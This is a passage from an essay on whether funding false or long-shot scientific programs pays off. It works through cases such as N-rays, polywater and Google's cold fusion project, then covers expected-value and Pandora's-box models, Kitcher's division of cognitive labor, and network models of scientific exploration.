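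Even so, the error may not have mattered much. Niepce de Saint-Victor's uranium results had led nowhere, although he wrote of an invisible radiation in 1861 and Becquerel's father mentioned his findings in a book, as Cartwright notes. By 1896, the discovery of X-rays had made invisible penetrating rays believable and led many laboratories to keep fluorescent salts next to photographic plates. One of these laboratories would probably have noticed uranium fogging a plate within a few years, whatever Poincaré had said.

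Making a discovery a few years earlier can still matter a great deal. In one of Gradowski's examples, childbed fever, doctors resisted for decades the idea that they carried the disease on their hands, and women died whom handwashing might have saved. But that idea was true. By the counterfactual test, false programs usually brought famous discoveries forward by only a modest amount of time.

### Failures, and an unusually careful audit

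The French physicist René Blondlot announced in 1903 that he had found a new radiation, which he called N-rays. The main evidence was a slight brightening of a faint spark or a dimly glowing screen, which dozens of other scientists also reported seeing. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and secretly removed a prism that was supposed to spread the rays into a spectrum, but Blondlot's team went on reporting the spectrum.

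Polywater lasted longer. In the 1960s Soviet chemists reported that water condensed in very thin quartz tubes became syrupy, boiled well above 100 °C and froze far below zero. Laboratories in Britain and the United States studied it and published hundreds of papers before chemists showed in the early 1970s that the tubes held ordinary water with impurities. Both episodes are now used as warnings to students, and neither is known for any other by-product.

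Cold fusion is more informative, because a well-equipped team later went back to it and agreed at the start to publish whatever it found. In March 1989 Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, two chemists working at the University of Utah, announced at a press conference that they had produced nuclear fusion on a laboratory bench. They had used palladium electrodes to pass a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. They claimed the apparatus gave off far more heat than chemistry could explain, and concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal. Other laboratories could not reproduce the heat reliably or find the radiation that fusion should emit, and within months most physicists had dropped the subject.

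Matt Trevithick, a manager at Google, thought scientists had judged cold fusion too quickly. In 2015 he recruited a team that grew to about 30 researchers, from institutions including the University of British Columbia, MIT and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Google spent $10 million on the project over about four years. Two Google engineers on the team had argued for spending 10 per cent of energy research money on high-risk ideas, 20 per cent on cutting-edge research and 70 per cent on core technologies (Greshko, 2019, *Cold fusion remains elusive—but these scientists may revive the quest*).

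The team tested three claims. The first was that palladium gives off excess heat once it holds at least seven deuterium atoms for every eight of its own. Palladium normally takes up much less than that, and the team passed the threshold only twice in several dozen attempts, according to Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019). The team also found errors in the usual way of measuring how much deuterium the metal holds, which relies on electrical resistance, and instead used X-rays to measure how much the metal had swollen.

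The second claim was that certain metal powders produce excess heat when hot and surrounded by hydrogen. The researchers built four very precise calorimeters to measure the heat and tested 420 samples of nickel powder. None gave clear evidence of excess heat. The third claim came from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where researchers in the 1990s fired pulses of charged deuterium at palladium and reported finding tritium, a product of fusion. The Google team ran similar experiments for weeks at a time and found no extra tritium.

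Curtis Berlinguette, a chemist at the University of British Columbia, and colleagues published the overall result in *Nature* as *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019). They had found no evidence of cold fusion but did not consider the case closed, partly because they had rarely reached the conditions under which it was supposed to happen. This shows how hard it is for null results to end a research program, since someone can always say that the next experiment should load the metal more fully. But the mere possibility that an idea is true is a poor reason to keep funding it.

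The project had real but modest by-products. By May 2019 it had produced ten peer-reviewed papers and three preprints, at about $770,000 per paper, though a count of papers is a crude measure. The researchers learned how hydrogen enters tiny particles of palladium, which matters for hydrogen storage, catalysts and sensors. They also found that ordinary fusion at low energies, although still extremely rare, happened 100 to 160 times more often than they had expected.

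Some of this led to further work. Berlinguette writes in *The Thunderbird Reactor* that studies of hydrogen in palladium led first to a new kind of chemical reactor and then to a benchtop machine, which he and colleagues described in *Nature* in August 2025. The machine fires deuterium into a palladium target, which causes a little fusion by well-understood means. When the team used electricity to push extra deuterium into the other side of the target, the fusion rate rose by 15 per cent. Meanwhile, the US government's energy research agency ARPA-E had put $10 million into an exploratory program on low-energy nuclear reactions, the name most people in the field now prefer for cold fusion.

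The machine uses far more energy than it produces. Nature Asia gives its output as about a billionth of a watt for 15 watts of input, a ratio of 15 billion to one. The science writer Philip Ball, in *Has the case for fusion gone cold?*, puts the ratio higher, at more than ten trillion to one. He thinks the result vindicates the team's decision to study hydrogen in palladium, but says it does not show that the original Utah claim had any merit.

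Research on fusion inside metals continued in 2026. Feldman (2026), in *Nuclear fusion persists at ultralow energies inside metal foils*, reported an experiment suggesting that the material around deuterium nuclei affects how they fuse. Berkeley Lab (2026) advertised a way to use fusion in metals as a radiation source that users can switch on and off. Believers in the original effect were also still working on it, including a French physicist with three decades in the subject whom Ventura (2026) interviewed in *Cold Fusion & LENR*. The physicist, who has a laboratory in his house near Avignon, reported 10 watts of excess heat from 10 grams of powder and was planning a reactor of several kilowatts.

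Cold fusion is not clear evidence for backing false programs, because most of the gains came from careful work on hydrogen in metals, which a funder could have supported under that name. The best argument for crediting cold fusion is that nobody had funded the work that way. The team believed that scientists had avoided some of this basic research because of its association with the scandal. If so, the false claim drew attention in 2015 to a subject it had helped drive scientists away from in 1989.

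### Harm beyond wasted money

Ten million dollars is a small loss for Google. The worst damage from false programs has come when governments acted on them.

Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist, rejected genetics and taught that treating a crop's seeds, for example by chilling them, could produce changes that later generations would inherit. Stalin backed him. In 1940 the police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist and a critic of Lysenko, and he died in prison in 1943. In 1948 Lysenko announced at a scientific meeting that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his views. Soviet universities stopped teaching genetics, laboratories closed, and the field did not recover until the mid-1960s. Coenen writes that Stalin's regime also suppressed research on the electrical activity of the brain.

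Gradowski herself gives a more recent example. President Thabo Mbeki's government in South Africa adopted theories that something other than a virus causes AIDS. On mainstream accounts, antiretroviral drugs might have saved hundreds of thousands of people if the government had rejected those theories.

Neither case gives much reason not to pay a few people to test an unlikely idea. Lysenko's program did its damage after it became compulsory and scientists who disagreed lost their jobs. Mbeki's government made health policy as if a theory were true, which goes beyond pursuing it in Laudan's sense. Orthodox theories can also crowd out their rivals, though usually less violently. Gradowski describes how Harvard researchers funded by the sugar industry wrote a review blaming heart disease on fat, and says the review held back research on sugar for nearly half a century.

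Still, pursuing an idea is harder to separate from accepting it in politics than in theory. A government grant can look like an endorsement, and Gradowski concedes that people who tolerate an idea may come to believe it, as she thinks Mbeki did.

### The case for tolerance, and its limits

Gradowski's argument is stronger than a list of vindicated heretics might suggest. She uses tolerance to mean, at a minimum, not interfering when someone else pursues a theory you reject. You can do that without believing the theory, and it takes very little money because most fringe researchers fund their own work. She also doubts that conventional science spends so carefully that it has nothing to spare. Several teams often test the same hypothesis on the same data, and others unknowingly repeat failed tests because journals rarely publish null results.

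She also doesn't think experts can safely limit their tolerance to promising theories, because people mostly call a theory "promising" after it has succeeded. Nearly all the successful fringe theories she has studied came from outsiders to the field, so a committee that required the right training would have rejected most of them.

Some checks also take very little effort. For centuries sailors described glowing seas that stretched to the horizon, and scientists routinely dismissed the reports as hallucinations. Ships reported 235 such events between 1915 and 1993. In 2005 researchers looked through old satellite images and found one of these glowing seas. Nobody had to believe the sailors or risk a career to do this, and someone could have done it years earlier.

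This is a convincing case for leaving people alone and for running cheap tests. But Gradowski also wants scientists to treat it as part of their duty to work out the most charitable version of a fringe theory when its supporters have not supplied one. At one week per theory, 1,000 theories would take about 20 years of expert time, and the experts who could do this well are the ones most in demand. Cutting duplicated work elsewhere in science would save some hours, but those hours could go to something better.

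The successes may also have come from competent, curious people who would have found something interesting with or without a false belief. Caton and Beck discovered brain waves while asking sensible questions about the senses. Berlinguette says the Google group did not set out to validate the old claims. In four years it produced better measurements than believers in cold fusion had in decades, although it also had far more money than most of them. If competence explains the successes, a funder should look for people who measure carefully and publish their failures, and pay little attention to how strange their hypotheses are.

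The history of the EEG does not fit this explanation perfectly. Forbes was one of the most skilled physiologists in America, and he mistook brain waves for the effects of building work. Caton gave up physiology. Berger was less skilled than either the Buch group or Adrian, but his false belief made him persist in a way that the others, though competent, had not. Blondlot, a respected experimenter, was persistent too, and kept defending N-rays after almost everyone outside France had given them up.

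A funder might be able to get some of that persistence from scientists who don't hold the belief. Berlinguette joined the Google project because ordinary grants gave scientists little or no chance to try ideas that would probably fail, and he valued having a safe place to try them. But Google's money lasted about four years, and Berger was still measuring blood flow four years into his own work.

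## How can the value of a long shot be calculated?

Before Google paid for its cold fusion project, someone had to judge that the idea was worth the money. Nobody can look up the success rate of such projects. But a funder can make the judgment explicit by estimating four quantities for each one:

- *p*, the probability that the central hypothesis is true
- *V*, the payoff if it is true
- *b*, the expected value of the project's by-products
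- *c*, the cost, including people's time

*V*, *b* and *c* have to be in the same unit, such as dollars. The project is worth pursuing if

pV + b > c.

A long shot might cost 10, pay 1,000 if it works and have a 2 per cent chance of working. Without by-products, it would return 20 on average, twice its cost, even though it would fail 49 times out of 50. The funder breaks even when the chance of success, *p*, equals (*c* − *b*)/*V*, where *c* is the cost, *b* is the value of the by-products and *V* is the payoff from success. Here that is 1 per cent, and by-products worth 5 would lower it to half a per cent.

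If *p* is close to zero, as it was for Berger's psychic energy, *pV* is negligible and the project can pass only if *b* is larger than *c*. Even then, the test shows only that the project is better than not spending the money. Orthodox research also yields by-products, and it has a decent chance of producing the intended results. Suppose that 10 units of orthodox work produce 12 units of intended results and 3 of by-products. The same amount of work on a hopeless hypothesis would have to produce more than 15 units of by-products to do better, which is over five times as much as the orthodox work produces.

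Unusual research may have an advantage in meeting that high bar. According to Mandler (2011), scientists who always choose the project with the highest expected value will tend to pick slight variations on existing work, when new lines of research would eventually produce more. New lines can generate more spin-off projects, and because they are riskier, they are also more likely to generate very valuable ones. Risk helps because scientists can drop the poor spin-offs and pursue the good ones, so a wide spread of outcomes is better than a narrow one with the same average. However, this is an argument for new research, and a false hypothesis need not be new. For example, a tenth attempt to detect N-rays would not have been a new line of research.

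### When only the best result counts

The inequality is applied to each project separately, which is fine if the projects' payoffs add up, as they do for vaccines against two different diseases. But often they don't add up, as when a company looking for a cheaper way to make a chemical develops several processes and will use only one.

The economist Martin Weitzman solved a version of this problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). He imagined a searcher, Pandora, facing several closed boxes. Each box costs something to open and contains a reward of unknown size. Pandora opens them one at a time, stops whenever she likes, and keeps only the largest reward she has found. She learns nothing about the other boxes from opening one.

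Weitzman gave each box an index, *z*, which is the guaranteed reward that would leave Pandora indifferent between taking it and opening the box. Suppose the box contains *V* with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. If she already has *z* in hand, opening the box costs *c* and gives her a chance *p* of improving her position by *V* − *z*. She is indifferent when c = p(V − z), which rearranges to

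z = V − c/p.

The term *c*/*p* would be the average cost of one success if she could keep buying boxes of this kind. Her best strategy is to open the box with the highest index first and stop when the best reward in hand exceeds the index of every box still closed.

Here is the rule applied to the long shot and a safer project:

| | Cost *c* | Payoff *V* | Probability *p* | Net value *pV* − *c* | Index *z* |
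|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe project | 10 | 100 | 0.5 | 40 | 80 |
| Long shot | 10 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 10 | 500 |

The safe project has four times the net value, but the funder should try the long shot first. If the long shot succeeds, the funder has no reason to pay for the safe project. But a funder who starts with the safe project should still try the long shot even after a success, because the 100 already gained is less than the long shot's index of 500. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later work, explains a similar example the same way. A searcher who opens the safer box first will open the riskier one next whatever she finds, so the first result doesn't help her decide what to do.

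Starting with the long shot is worth 10 + 0.98 × 40 = 49.2, because the funder goes on to the safe project 98 per cent of the time. Starting with the safe project is worth 49.0. The difference of 0.2 is the 2 per cent chance of not having to pay the safe project's cost of 10. The safe project alone is worth 40, so adding the long shot is worth about 9, whichever project goes first.

The order matters relatively more in Weitzman's own example. A company is considering two manufacturing technologies, alpha and omega. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. With interest at 10 per cent a period, alpha alone is worth 55.5. Trying alpha first, then omega if necessary, is worth 55.9, and the reverse order is worth 56.3. About half of the small gain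 from having omega as an option therefore comes from trying it first.

A funder who can afford only one project should still choose the safe one, and Weitzman makes the same point about alpha. Long shots move up the order because their payoffs are larger, not because they are unlikely. If every project would win the same prize, *V* is the same for all of them, and the rule is to start with the one that has the highest probability of success per dollar. For example, if two rival explanations of a disease would lead to equally good cures, a funder should test the less likely one first only if testing it is enough cheaper to make up for its lower probability of success.

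In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), Charles Sanders Peirce similarly advised scientists to test a hypothesis that takes two or three days before one that takes a month, even if the quick one seems a good deal less likely. For example, a three-day test with a 10 per cent chance of success offers about 3.3 percentage points of that chance per day of testing, while a thirty-day test with a 60 per cent chance offers 2.

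By-products worth *b* reduce the cost of opening a box, so the index becomes z = V − (c − b)/p. Weitzman notes in a footnote that a box's cost could be negative if opening it brings a gain that adds to whatever else Pandora finds. By-products worth 5 would raise the long shot's index from 500 to 750. When a hypothesis is almost certainly false, *p* is so small that the index falls far below zero if *b* is even slightly less than *c*, and Pandora should leave the box closed. If *b* is greater than *c*, she should open it whatever else is on the list.

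### Dividing a workforce

Pandora waits for each result before choosing the next box, but a scientific field has hundreds of people who all have to work on something now. The philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how a field should divide them. His paper *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) opens with a fable about chemistry in 1787, when Antoine Lavoisier's new theory was overtaking the older theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Suppose the evidence favoured phlogiston by 51 to 49 just before noon one day, and an experiment at noon reversed the odds. If every chemist worked on the better-supported theory, the whole field would switch theories that afternoon. Kitcher thinks anyone in charge of the field would consider this a bad use of its chemists, however rational each of them was.

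Kitcher then works through a case in which chemists can look for the structure of a molecule by two methods, one more promising than the other. The following example uses his model with particular numbers. A field has 100 researchers and two programs. Exactly one program can solve the problem, and everyone agrees that the probability is 0.9 for the favourite and 0.1 for its rival. Each researcher who works on the right program has an independent 5 per cent chance of solving it, so *n* of them succeed with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ. With *n* people on the favourite and the rest on the rival, the field's chance of success is

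0.9 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ) + 0.1 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰⁻ⁿ).

| Favourite | Rival | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 89.5% |
| 90 | 10 | 93.1% |
| 71 | 29 | 95.4% |
| 50 | 50 | 92.3% |

The best split puts about 71 people on the favourite and 29 on the rival, although everybody thinks the rival is probably wrong. Even an equal split is better than putting all 100 on the favourite. If the favourite is right, 99 people will almost certainly solve the problem, so the hundredth adds only 0.03 percentage points to the chance of success. The first person on the rival adds half a percentage point, about 18 times as much.

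Peirce had the general rule in *Economy of Research*. He advised starting with the most rewarding study and continuing until it is no more rewarding than beginning another, then working on both at rates that keep them equally rewarding. For the two programs, this gives Kitcher's formula, which we can write as

n = N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂)/2k.

*N* is the number of researchers, *p₁* and *p₂* are the probabilities of the two programs, and *k* measures how quickly a program responds to extra people. Here *k* is −ln 0.95, or about 0.051. The favourite gets half the workforce plus about 21 people, so it leads its rival by about 43. The lead depends on the odds and on *k*, but not on the size of the workforce. With 200 researchers the best split is about 121 to 79, and the rival's share rises from 29 to 39 per cent.

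The best split assigns nobody to a rival if *p₂*/*p₁* is below 0.95ᴺ, because even the last researcher then adds more to the chance of success by working on the favourite. This threshold is about 0.6 per cent for 100 researchers and about 0.004 per cent for 200, so doubling the workforce makes it sensible to work on ideas more than a hundred times less likely. If the second 100 people also work on the favourite, the chance of success rises only from 89.5 to 90 per cent, whereas the best split of all 200 raises it to 99.6. Cheap research labour, such as AI research agents may provide, would also widen the range of ideas worth trying.

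One of the model's generous assumptions is that the first few people on a program are the most productive. Kitcher also considers programs that need a critical mass, where a handful of people achieve very little. If the field has enough people to exhaust the possibilities of both programs, it should still pursue both. If the whole workforce is at most enough for one, everyone should join the more promising one. A field that assigns one researcher to each of twenty long shots may therefore be wasting the effort of all twenty researchers.

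The model also leaves out by-products, so it assigns no researchers to a program that everyone knows to be false, however useful its instruments might be. In the example, it assigns 29 people to the rival only because the experts might be wrong.

Kitcher suggested that ambition, rather than altruism, might divide scientists between programs, because a scientist who wants a prize has a reason to leave a crowded program for an emptier one. In this example, however, nobody would move. If everyone on the winning program has an equal chance at the prize, each of 100 people on the favourite has about a 0.9 per cent chance of getting it, while someone who moves alone to the rival has a 0.5 per cent chance. With 200 researchers, four would move, but the best number is 79. Kitcher recognised that his mechanism works only if the rival is not too unlikely to succeed, which excludes many of the ideas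 that people call long shots.

### Fifty attempts at four ideas

In Kitcher's model, extra researchers help because each makes an independent attempt. If two hundred people all try the same thing, they may do no better than one.

If a funder backs 50 independent long shots, each with a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64 per cent. But if the 50 proposals are variations on four ideas, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98⁴, or 8 per cent. The exponent should therefore be the effective number of ideas, which is the number of distinct ideas in the set after discounting near-duplicates.

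If each attempt costs 10 and the funder can collect the payoff of 1,000 only once, 50 independent attempts make an average profit of 136, while 50 attempts spread over only four ideas lose an average of 422. Trying each of the four ideas once would make an average of 38. Even if every idea is distinct, the funder should stop at 35 attempts, because any further attempt is too likely to repeat another's success to cover its cost on average.

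Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, studied the same problem with a more general model. They assumed that society benefits only from the best result among several parallel projects, since making the same discovery twice adds little. Society therefore gains if two projects become less likely to succeed or fail together, provided each is as good as before. They also found that competition pushes researchers towards projects that are too similar, because when the winner takes all the credit, each scientist has a strong interest in being the one who makes the discovery, while society benefits whoever makes it.

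Some repetition is useful. Dasgupta and Maskin exclude independent confirmation from their argument, because confirming a discovery is a different service from making one. A second team may also succeed with a good idea that the first team tested badly. The Google group rarely managed to load its palladium fully, so a single failure would have shown very little about the idea. But a funder who pays for repetition should do so knowingly.

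### The cost of checking

Two popular essays make the case for bad ideas sound much easier than these calculations suggest. In *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out* (2019), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagines a box that produces a scientific hypothesis at the press of a button. Half of its hypotheses are false, and the other half are as important as relativity. Finding an important one would therefore take two tests on average, or "two Eddingtons", after Arthur Eddington, the astronomer who tested relativity during an eclipse. Alexander considers this an excellent trade, and guesses that the box would still be well worth having if its success rate were 10 per cent, 1 per cent or even 0.1 per cent.

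Alexander concludes that we should judge original thinkers by their best ideas. Isaac Newton spent years looking for codes in the Bible, but physicists could take his theory of gravity and ignore the rest. So someone with one good new idea and ninety-nine terrible ones is more worth reading than someone who is never badly wrong and never surprising.

The two Eddingtons are the *c*/*p* in Weitzman's index, with *c* counting only the work of checking. At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, *c*/*p* rises to 1,000 Eddingtons, but Alexander doesn't redo the calculation. A cure for cancer might still be worth that much work, but few other discoveries would be. He also says that coming up with an original idea is much harder than judging one, which is true only in some fields. Thinking of a possible new use for an old drug may take a minute, while finding out whether it works may take years and hundreds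 of patients. Physicists could ignore Newton's Bible codes because the codes had nothing to do with physics, but ninety-nine wrong theories of gravity would have taken them far longer to deal with.

Alexander does accept that a long record of stupid ideas should make us more suspicious of the next one and less willing to spend time on it. A commenter who had once used Alexander's argument to recommend an unreliable thinker now considered that recommendation a mistake. The commenter wrote that communities also need to vet people, so that members can build on accepted conclusions without re-examining each one. Alexander mostly agreed.

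The psychologist Adam Mastroianni made a related argument in 2023 in his newsletter, Experimental History. He distinguishes between weak-link problems, where overall quality depends on the worst cases, and strong-link problems, where it depends on the best. Food safety is a weak-link problem, because one poisonous product can kill people. Music is a strong-link problem, because listeners play the songs they like and ignore the rest. Mastroianni thinks science is also a strong-link problem, because good theories last and bad ones eventually disappear. In his view, trying to keep out bad research therefore does little good and may keep out the best research as well. He estimates that scientists spend a combined total of about 15,000 years on peer review every year.

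Max Tabarrok's *A Model of Strong Link Science and Peer Review* graphs a project's eventual impact against its quality. The curve stays low for poor and average work and then rises steeply, so a few projects account for most of the impact. Using peer review to remove the worse half of projects raises average quality considerably but hardly changes average impact. If reviewing takes substantial resources, science may be better off without it.

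Mastroianni counts the time reviewers spend, and admits in passing that worse ideas can use up resources. He doesn't count the time readers would need to find the good work if nobody filtered the papers first. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, of which 10 are important. A scientist who reads 100 a year, chosen at random, will find one important paper a year on average. If the field publishes 9,000 more papers a year, none of them important, she will need ten years on average to find one. She has lost most of the benefit of the best work, even though that work is as good as ever and the extra papers contain no dangerous errors. Music listeners avoid this problem because they can reject a song in seconds.

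Some science is unlike music because, as one of Mastroianni's readers pointed out, people who use research in their jobs depend on the quality of ordinary studies. For example, a doctor choosing between two common drugs needs the average trial to be sound, and isn't helped by a brilliant paper in another field.

Scientists can't assume that someone else will check the work, either. *Above a Swamp*, a theoretical paper by the economists Kiri, Lacetera and Zirulia, assumes that checking other people's work takes effort, just as producing new findings does. In their basic model, some low-quality science always remains. They add that when nobody in a field is finding bad research, it may be because nobody is checking for it.

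We can include checking in the original inequality by splitting *c* into *w*, the cost of doing the work, and *t*, the cost of testing the result properly:

pV + b > w + t.

Suppose the long shot's cost of 10 is 8 for the work and 2 for the test. Without by-products, it breaks even at a probability of 1 per cent. If AI agents do the work for almost nothing, the break-even probability falls to 0.2 per cent, but it can't fall further unless testing gets cheaper too. If the test is sometimes wrong, most of the very unlikely ideas that pass it may be false. In Kitcher's model, cheap labor lowered the threshold enormously because he assumed that everyone can recognise a correct answer.

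### Finding the numbers

All of these formulas need values for *p*, *V* and *b*, and none of them helps a funder find any.

Small errors in *p* matter much more for long shots than for ordinary projects. If the safe project's probability is really 0.25 instead of 0.5, its index falls from 80 to 60 and it is still a good investment. If the long shot's is 0.01 instead of 0.02, its index falls from 500 to zero and it has no expected profit. Few experts could tell a 1 per cent chance from a 2 per cent chance. Kitcher treats the probabilities as known, but calls this an idealization that stands in for scientists' rough judgments. Peirce thought the likelihoods people assign to untested hypotheses are "mostly merely subjective". He made an exception for extreme cases, and would have refused to spend time on a man's claim that he could turn lead into gold.

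*V* is also hard to estimate, partly because a discovery can change which research is worth doing next. Carnehl and Schneider (2025), in *A Quest for Knowledge*, model this effect and find that the most valuable discoveries are at an intermediate distance from what is already known. Gans (2025), in *A Simplified Quest for Knowledge*, explains their idea by placing questions along a line, where neighbouring questions have related answers. Answering a question right next to a known one adds little, while answering one very far away leaves a wide gap in which nobody can guess the answers with confidence.

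Carnehl and Schneider still find a case for moonshots, which they define as research on more novel questions than would be best if only the immediate benefit counted. Such research can be worthwhile because it guides later researchers. Gans shows that this case depends on research being costly. In his two-period model, where research costs nothing, an ideal planner never leaps far ahead and then returns to fill in the gap. So if AI made research much cheaper, this argument for moonshots might weaken and Kitcher's argument for unlikely programs might strengthen.

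The inequality is also easy to abuse. If a working cold fusion reactor were worth a trillion dollars, Google's $10 million would have been a good bet at odds of one in 100,000, even if it produced no by-products. Anyone can make a hopeless project look worthwhile by promising a large enough payoff, as inventors of perpetual motion machines do. A funder who accepts such numbers can't use the inequality to choose between a thousand proposals that all satisfy it.

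The estimate of *b* has the least evidence, since nobody has counted what failed programs left behind. A funder can ask applicants what would be useful about their work if the hypothesis were false. The Google team could have mentioned better measurements of hydrogen in metals, but in 1924 Berger could hardly have promised a test for epilepsy.

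## Do scientific communities explore too little?

A planner could use Kitcher's formula to decide how many researchers to put on an unlikely program, but most fields have no planner. Scientists choose their own problems, within the limits of what funders will pay for and journals will publish. A field explores too little if it would discover more by moving some people or money from its popular programs to its neglected ones.

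Many scientists think that scientific communities normally explore too little. Buchanan, in *In search of the black swans*, reports that the physicist Lee Smolin divides scientists into hill climbers, who improve established theories in small steps, and valley crossers, who leave a good position to look for a higher peak elsewhere. Smolin thinks universities have pushed out valley crossers by treating the skills of a hill climber as the mark of a good scientist. Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, argues that science as a whole is stuck on a lower peak. One of his examples is the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, who proposed in 1894 that a wing gets its lift from air circulating around it. Mathematical physicists in Cambridge dismissed the idea, partly because Lanchester was an outsider, and the British accepted it only after German engineers had shown that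 it gave workable predictions.

Like Wegener, Lanchester was right. His case shows that a field can neglect a good idea, but not that fields usually neglect too many. To investigate whether they do, philosophers have built models of how scientists choose what to work on, and economists have measured what happens when funding or competition changes.

### Rewarding only the first

The first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit, and someone who makes it independently a month later gets very little. Strevens (2003) argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* that this way of giving credit divides researchers among programs rather well.

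Suppose two programs are trying to make the same vaccine. Program A has an 80 per cent chance of success and program B has a 50 per cent chance, independently of A. If both succeed, A finishes first. Society needs only one vaccine, so B is useful only if A fails and B succeeds, which has a 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 per cent, chance of happening. A funder who rewarded every successful team would pay B half the time, five times as often as society needed B's work, so too many people would join B. If the funder rewarded only the first team to succeed, it would pay B only in the 10 per cent of cases in which society needed B's work.

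The same rule keeps scientists from all joining A, because the members of a program share its prize. Suppose the prize is 100, there are 90 scientists, and, for simplicity, each program's chance of success stays the same however many people join. With 80 scientists on A and 10 on B, each can expect to earn 1, and nobody gains by moving. In Strevens's full model, as in Kitcher's, a program's chances improve as people join it.

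So the priority rule sends some people to the less promising program and also limits how many go. This works only if scientists have a fair idea of each program's chances and the first announcement is true. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, points out that Strevens assumes findings will replicate, when many don't, and that the rule discourages scientists from checking, because someone who repeats another scientist's experiment isn't first.

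Dasgupta and Maskin found that competition pushes researchers towards projects that are too similar. This is compatible with Strevens's account, though the two seem to conflict. Strevens takes the programs as given and asks how many people join each one, while Dasgupta and Maskin let researchers decide how similar to make their projects. A field could therefore have the right number of people on each of its two programs even if it should have chosen different ones.

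Neither argument gives much support to a program whose central hypothesis is false. Such a program will never reach the goal first, so its members earn credit only if one of their by-products is a discovery that people value for itself.

### Doctors who share their results too quickly

Scientists also learn from one another's results. In papers published in 2007 and 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman showed that this can lead a whole community to abandon the better theory.

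*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes the 2007 model with a medical example. Doctors choose between an old drug, which they know works for 50 per cent of patients, and a new one, which they know works for either 50.1 or 49.9 per cent. The true rate is 50.1 per cent. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence that the new drug is better. In every round, doctors who think it is probably better give it to 1,000 patients, and the others prescribe the old drug. They all then update their confidence by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. In one version all the doctors see each other's results, and in another they form a ring and each sees only their own results and those of two neighbours.

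The danger comes from bad luck. With drugs this similar, about 46 per cent of batches of 1,000 patients make the new drug look worse than the old one. Suppose ten doctors are all using the new drug, and one of them is 55 per cent confident in it. If she sees only her own 1,000 patients, the chance that one round makes her give it up is about 5 per cent. In the ring, where she sees 3,000 patients, it is about 15 per cent, and if she sees all 10,000, it is about 24 per cent. The chance rises because more data moves her opinion further, and early on it often moves her opinion in the wrong direction.

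When everyone sees the same unlucky results, they may all give up the new drug at once. Nobody then collects more evidence about it, so the mistake is permanent. In a ring, a few doctors are likely to miss the bad news and keep prescribing the drug, and their later results can win the others back. Zollman found that fully connected groups reached agreement faster but were more often wrong. Doctors who started with very strong opinions protected the group in the same way as a sparse network, because they kept testing a drug that others would have dropped.

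Zollman's real-world example was the stomach ulcer. In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist named Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomach. According to Zollman, this widely read study ended research on a bacterial cause until Marshall and Warren revived it. But papers from the decade before Palmer's study suggest that researchers had already lost interest in bacteria.

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with many other settings, at least 10,000 times for each, and found that sparse communication helps only in a narrow range of them. With ten doctors each treating 1,000 patients per round, the ring's advantage shrinks to less than two percentage points if the new drug works for 51 per cent of patients. It disappears at 52.5 per cent, where only about one batch in twenty is misleading. Larger communities also have little to gain. With 100 doctors and the original 50.1 per cent,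 the fully connected group chose the better drug 99.12 per cent of the time and took 20 rounds on average. The ring chose it every time but took 1,977 rounds.

A community would therefore benefit from talking less only when it is small, its samples are small and the rival theories are hard to tell apart. These are also the conditions in which scientists most need each other's data. Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies, such as demanding more evidence before anyone drops a theory, or having some people keep testing the less popular option. In a related model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, each agent spends a fixed share of rounds trying the option that looks worse. Sparse networks do better when that share is 5 per cent, but at 35 per cent the fully connected network does best, because the agents already explore enough.

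The best theoretical reason to expect too little exploration is that the person who explores bears the risk, while everyone gets the information. A doctor who tries the drug that looks worse expects worse results for her own patients, but the whole profession learns from them. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, therefore describes exploration as a public good that individuals may undersupply if left to themselves. He also reports several laboratory experiments in which groups of volunteers searched for good solutions. Limiting what they could see of each other's attempts sometimes improved the group's result. In both the models and the experiments, the benefit of diversity depends on the problem being difficult, because almost everyone solves an easy problem anyway.

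### Mavericks and followers

Zollman's model has only two options. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) gave their scientists a landscape to search, laid out as a large grid. Each square is one approach to a research topic, meaning a combination of a question, methods and background theories. The height of a square is the significance of what a scientist would learn there. Most of the grid is flat, with two hills. Scientists start at scattered points and move one square at a time, seeing only the adjacent squares.

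*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, by Weisberg and Muldoon, simulates scientists searching a landscape for higher ground. Some ignore everyone else and climb whenever the ground rises. Followers prefer explored neighbouring squares that are better than the one they are on. Mavericks avoid explored squares if there is a fresh one to try. According to the abstract, groups of followers did worse than scientists who ignored everyone else, and groups of mavericks "vastly" outperformed both. Adding mavericks to a group of followers made the followers more productive too, so Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that a mixture would be ideal in many fields.

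The mavericks did well partly because of how success was measured. One of the two main measures was the share of valuable squares that anyone had visited, and mavericks follow a rule against visiting the same square twice. The model also assumes that one visit reveals everything about a square, so a second team can never correct the first.

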